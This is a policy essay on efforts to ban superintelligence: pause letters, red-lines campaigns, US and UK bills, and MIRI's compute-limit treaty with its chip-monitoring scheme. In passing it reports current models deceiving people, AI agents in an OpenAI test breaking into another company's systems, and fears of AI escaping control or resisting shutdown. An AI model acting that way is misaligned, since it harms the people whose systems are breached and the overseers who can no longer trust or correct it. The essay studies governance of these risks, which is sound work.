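Anthropic now promises its most demanding safeguards only if its rivals adopt them too, and other leading developers have set similar conditions. Campaigners have therefore asked governments for bans that would bind every developer. Their main target is superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly every mental task. The 1925 gas protocol and the 1995 laser protocol banned the use of certain weapons but not their production. A ban on superintelligence would have to forbid building it, because the ban's supporters expect that nobody could control it once it was built.

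### The pause letter

On March 22, 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted a public and verifiable pause that included every key developer, and a government moratorium if the companies didn't act quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk.

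No leading laboratory announced a pause. Seven weeks after the letter, Google said it was training Gemini, a competitor to GPT-4, and in July Musk announced his own AI company, xAI. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. That was close to what the letter asked for, but Altman criticized the letter and did not attribute the decision to it. In Meyer's terms, OpenAI may have complied for a while without the letter having any effect.

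The threshold "more powerful than GPT-4" was memorable but hard to enforce. OpenAI had kept the model's size and the computation used to train it secret, so a rival could not know in advance which training runs would cross the threshold. Each company would also have had to stop without being able to check whether the others had stopped.

### A deadline and a prohibition

In September 2025, campaigners launched the broader *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the UN General Assembly. It asked governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". More than 300 prominent people and 90 organizations have signed. The signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief information security officer, but neither company has signed. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, signed as an organization.

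The campaign gives examples of possible red lines, such as AI that copies or significantly improves itself without human permission, or that people cannot shut down. It does not endorse any particular one and leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats. This probably made the call easier to sign, but it gave states a deadline without a specific rule to converge on. By contrast, when Canada's foreign minister set a deadline for the mine treaty, he was offering to host the signing of a ban whose content everyone already knew.

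The organizers hoped that by the end of 2026 either the General Assembly would invite negotiations or a group of willing states would start them. As of early December, neither appears to have happened. The campaign can point to workshops with diplomats from more than twenty countries, where the same six areas of risk kept coming up.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a shorter statement, signed by tens of thousands of people, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would be lifted only once scientists broadly agreed that the work could be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supported it. Developers could have waited out the pause proposed in 2023, but this ban would last until someone had shown that superintelligence could be built safely. Campaigners against mines had reversed the burden of proof in a similar way.

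### Recursive self-improvement

By 2026 attention had moved to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable successors. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow everyone together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, a more modest request than a ban.

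In September, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control (Aguirre, 2026, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*). Within days, more than 27 heads of state and government had signed. Brakel (2026), the Future of Life Institute's policy director, responded in *We must pressure AI companies* by calling for immediate limits on AI self-improvement. Skai.gr (2026), a Greek news site, reported a similar appeal from current and former AI researchers.

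On September 24, groups that included the organizers of the red lines campaign went further in AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), which asks governments to limit recursive self-improvement until it can be done safely. Because companies now "set, measure, and judge their own limits", the statement asks governments to turn the companies' thresholds into a common one that independent bodies verify. Auditors would decide what to test and could publish the results. The statement fixes the main fault of the 2025 call by naming one practice and suggesting where to start in defining it. Four days later, 22 organizations and nine individuals supported it, far fewer than supported the earlier call.

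### The American and British bills

On September 23, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented a bill to ban superintelligence permanently in the United States. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that the ban covers any system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. The bill would also pause the most advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, and would require the department to work with the State Department toward an international ban.

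The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans, or modify the system's own functions. A strict reading could outlaw models already on sale, since researchers have repeatedly found current models deceiving people. The bill has little chance of passing in a Republican Congress, and President Trump opposes international control of AI.

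In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill on September 8 that the campaign group ControlAI had drafted. ControlAI's draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines superintelligence as a system that could seriously damage national security by defeating or evading the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Under the draft, anyone who intentionally or recklessly works toward such a system could go to prison for life, and a company could have to pay £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

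The draft also makes it a crime to pursue automated AI research, but research counts as automated only if no person approved its goals and methods before each important stage. A company could stay within the law by employing someone to approve every stage of an AI-run project, as officers reportedly approved the targets that Lavender had marked. The offenses also don't cover work done wholly abroad, so Google DeepMind, which is based in London, could move the forbidden research to California.

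Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back an MP's bill to ban superintelligent AI. The government declined before the bill's second reading, set for November 13. Bills from individual MPs very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

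### What has changed so far

None of these bans has become law. The British government has left room for narrower measures on national security, Figueiredo (2026) reports in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*. It has shifted less in its diplomacy. When the Conservative peer Zac Goldsmith asked what it was discussing with other governments about regulating superintelligence, its reply described sharing information and testing methods but mentioned no talks on a treaty (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Parliament has at least scheduled a debate on the subject, led by a Welsh nationalist MP, which Davies (2026) announced in November in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*.

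Companies' public statements have changed more than the law has. *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in June Anthropic asked AI laboratories, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models begin building their successors. In September, Altman and Amodei told the UN Security Council that they wanted international cooperation and common testing standards. It is hard to credit the campaigns with this shift, because either of two other developments that summer could have alarmed executives on its own. AI agents in an OpenAI test broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and the companies' own models were taking over more of their research.

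No major developer is known to have stopped pursuing superintelligence or automated research. The training delay that Anthropic announced in November comes closest to what campaigners wanted, but Amodei was already arguing for a slower pace, so the campaign may not have caused it.

Twelve days before that announcement, Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) accused the company of using its warnings as cover. The institute cited a 2023 investor pitch for an algorithm AI could use to teach itself, and the company's disclosure that its Claude models write more than 90 percent of its code. Signatories of the statement it was promoting included the psychologist Steven Pinker and Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI. Anthropic's work does contrast with its warnings, but much of the evidence comes from its own filings,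 so it is a poor example of concealment. Amodei has written that self-improvement "must be pursued very carefully, if at all", so he accepts that it needs a justification. Finnemore and Sikkink would see this as a trace of a norm, though a weak one, since the work continues.

### Ban first or verify first

Supporters of an early ban think that a prohibition can be useful before anyone can police it. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, argues that governments should act now instead of waiting for another warning. Sobel writes that the British measure would "compel the government to reckon with the threats", and reports that more than 125 parliamentarians have recognized superintelligence as a security threat. On this view, a clear rule stigmatizes the development of superintelligence and gives governments an outcome to converge on, and inspections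 can come later. The campaign to ban landmines followed roughly this order.

There is some evidence for the mechanism among AI researchers. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed *Pacing the Frontier* because it "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. An engineer who privately favored a slowdown now knows that more than a thousand colleagues might support one. The stigma is weaker among politicians. Campaigners want to make "superintelligence" a shameful word, but in the same week that Sanders and Casar presented their bill, Trump told the UN that he would use it for AI in general because "artificial" makes the technology sound fake.

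Few of the campaigners think a ban is enough without verification. The red lines campaign wants an independent body to oversee any treaty, and ControlAI's draft gives inspectors the right to test a company's systems without the company watching. The campaigners and their critics disagree mostly about whether the ban or the means of verifying it should come first.

Critics of an early ban think it would give the lead to whoever ignores it. Cappelletti describes the possibility that China would continue while the United States slows as a central argument against sweeping restrictions. Trump said at the UN that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Some people who want a deal share the worry. Representative Ro Khanna asked for an agreement with China on "basic inspections", and Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, has called for an "enforceable, verifiable" one.

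The 2025 draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to prevent superintelligence, accepts the critics' premise. Its four contributors estimate that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a deal between only those two countries would probably fail within a couple of years, when the next country caught up. They conclude that the ban has to be global and verified, whereas Trump concludes that America has to win.

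Casar replies to the critics that voluntary commitments based on a company's own appetite for risk are "not how this works in any other industry". That is a good argument for regulating American companies, but a US law doesn't bind laboratories in China.

A third group considers a ban premature or harmful. The British government prefers to have existing regulators deal with most AI at the point of use. Steinhauser praised Sanders and Casar for taking the risk seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". In 2023 Andrew Ng, a cofounder of the Google Brain research team, called even a six-month pause a terrible idea, partly because he saw no realistic way to stop every team without government intervention, which he thought would be worse. MIRI's researchers share several of this group's concerns, conceding that their own plan would forgo useful AI, impose losses on industry and markets,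 give up the American lead, and create some risk of authoritarian control. They accept these drawbacks because they expect superintelligence to escape human control, and someone who thinks that unlikely has little reason to accept them.

### Why a capability is harder to ban than a weapon

A mine inspector knows what a mine looks like. No such agreement exists for superintelligence, as the proposals so far show.

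| Proposal | Where it draws the line | Can anyone check before the system exists? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 letter | More powerful than GPT-4 | No, because GPT-4's training was secret |
| October 2025 statement | Far better than all people at nearly all mental tasks | No |
| American bill | Beyond human cognitive ability, or able to destroy or disempower humanity | Only by testing earlier models for the precursor traits |
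| British draft | Able to defeat or evade the state's forces | Only through the precursors it lists, such as computing power and hacking skill |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Training that uses more than 10²⁴ operations | Yes, if inspectors can find the chips |

By the time a system meets the definitions closest to what people fear, it may be too late to ban it. A government also cannot test whether a system would defeat its army without taking the risk it wants to avoid. The definition that inspectors could apply is based on computation, which is an imperfect guide to danger.

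The forbidden work is also hard to separate from ordinary research. A team that makes a model better at writing software may also be making it better at AI research, and a model that can find security holes for defenders can also find them for attackers. The Soviet Union hid germ weapons behind vaccine work, but it still needed fermenters and a test range. An AI company can do forbidden and permitted work on the same computers with the same staff. Under the British draft, it is no defense to say that the forbidden work was an adjunct to other research. This would make prosecution easier but wouldn't help inspectors detect the work.

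The reward for being the only builder may be larger for superintelligence than for any of the weapons discussed earlier. In the first section's game, a lone builder got 5 and mutual restraint was worth 4, so a stigma of 1.5 was enough to make restraint possible. If a lone builder of superintelligence expected 10, the same stigma would leave it with 8.5, still more than 4, and it would build even if it were certain its rival would not. Restraint would be possible only if the stigma exceeded 6.

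Fear of a catastrophe can deter a builder when stigma can't. Suppose the builder believes there is a 10 percent chance that its system will cause a catastrophe instead of bringing the prize. Building alone is then worth 9 minus a tenth of the loss from the catastrophe, so restraint is better if that loss is above 50. Anyone who takes human extinction seriously would set the loss far higher. The debate over a ban is therefore largely about the danger, and a ban that many well-informed governments supported might work mainly by persuading the others that the danger is real. But if only one rival is persuaded, the other still builds.

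### A treaty that counts chips

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI proposes a treaty and cites the blinding laser protocol as a precedent, but the two agreements have little in common beyond forbidding something before anyone has used it. MIRI's drafters assume that the parties will not trust one another, so their treaty would depend on inspectors, which the laser protocol does not have.

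The red lines campaign chooses its precedents less carefully. It cites the Biological Weapons Convention as proof that hostile powers can cooperate, though the Soviet Union was expanding its biological weapons program when it signed. The campaign's better example is the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors have overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons.

Under MIRI's treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that aims to include every country. The treaty would forbid training any model with more than 10²⁴ operations, and would require monitoring and approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The upper limit is low enough to rule out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which took about 4 × 10²⁴. Nobody could keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000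 in 2025.

These two limits work together. An H100 running at half its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 of them would need about two years to reach 10²⁴. But a defector who linked 100 such clusters in secret, for roughly $50 million, could get there in about a week if the connections between them did not slow the work. Slow connections would be a serious obstacle, though better methods for training across distant sites would reduce it. The treaty therefore needs provisions for finding chips as well as limiting them.

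MIRI's researchers think several kinds of checks are practical, mainly because advanced AI needs thousands of expensive, specialized chips that few companies supply.

| What the coalition checks | How | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Existing chips | Sales records, mandatory reports, intelligence, power use, whistleblowers, challenge inspections | Many chips have already been sold, and small clusters are easy to hide |
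| New chips | Tracking from the factory | It depends on production staying concentrated |
| What the chips are doing | Inspectors on site at first, tamper-resistant devices on the chips later | The devices need development, and inspectors may learn trade secrets |
| Forbidden research | Interviews and whistleblowers | An idea needs no factory |

The first three checks resemble arms control, and intelligence agencies have long experience with tracing supply chains. The research restrictions are the least convincing part of the plan, which includes them because better algorithms get more out of the same computation. If the computation needed for a given result halved each year, after three years a run of 10²⁴ operations would do what takes 8 × 10²⁴ today, twice what DeepSeek-R1 used. The coalition could lower the limit, but it would have to monitor smaller clusters, which are harder to find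 and more often belong to universities and ordinary businesses.

The treaty would use export controls, sanctions and visa bans against holdouts, and if these failed, the coalition could disrupt a holdout's project. Attacking a nuclear-armed state's data center could start a war, so the threat of disruption is credible mainly against weaker states. The United States and China would have to rely on each other's inspectors, and each would have to believe that the other also fears superintelligence.

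The researchers say the political will for this does not exist, and they propose building up to the full agreement in stages. Locating chips is a sensible place to start, because governments can do it without agreeing on what superintelligence is, and there will be more chips to find each year they wait.
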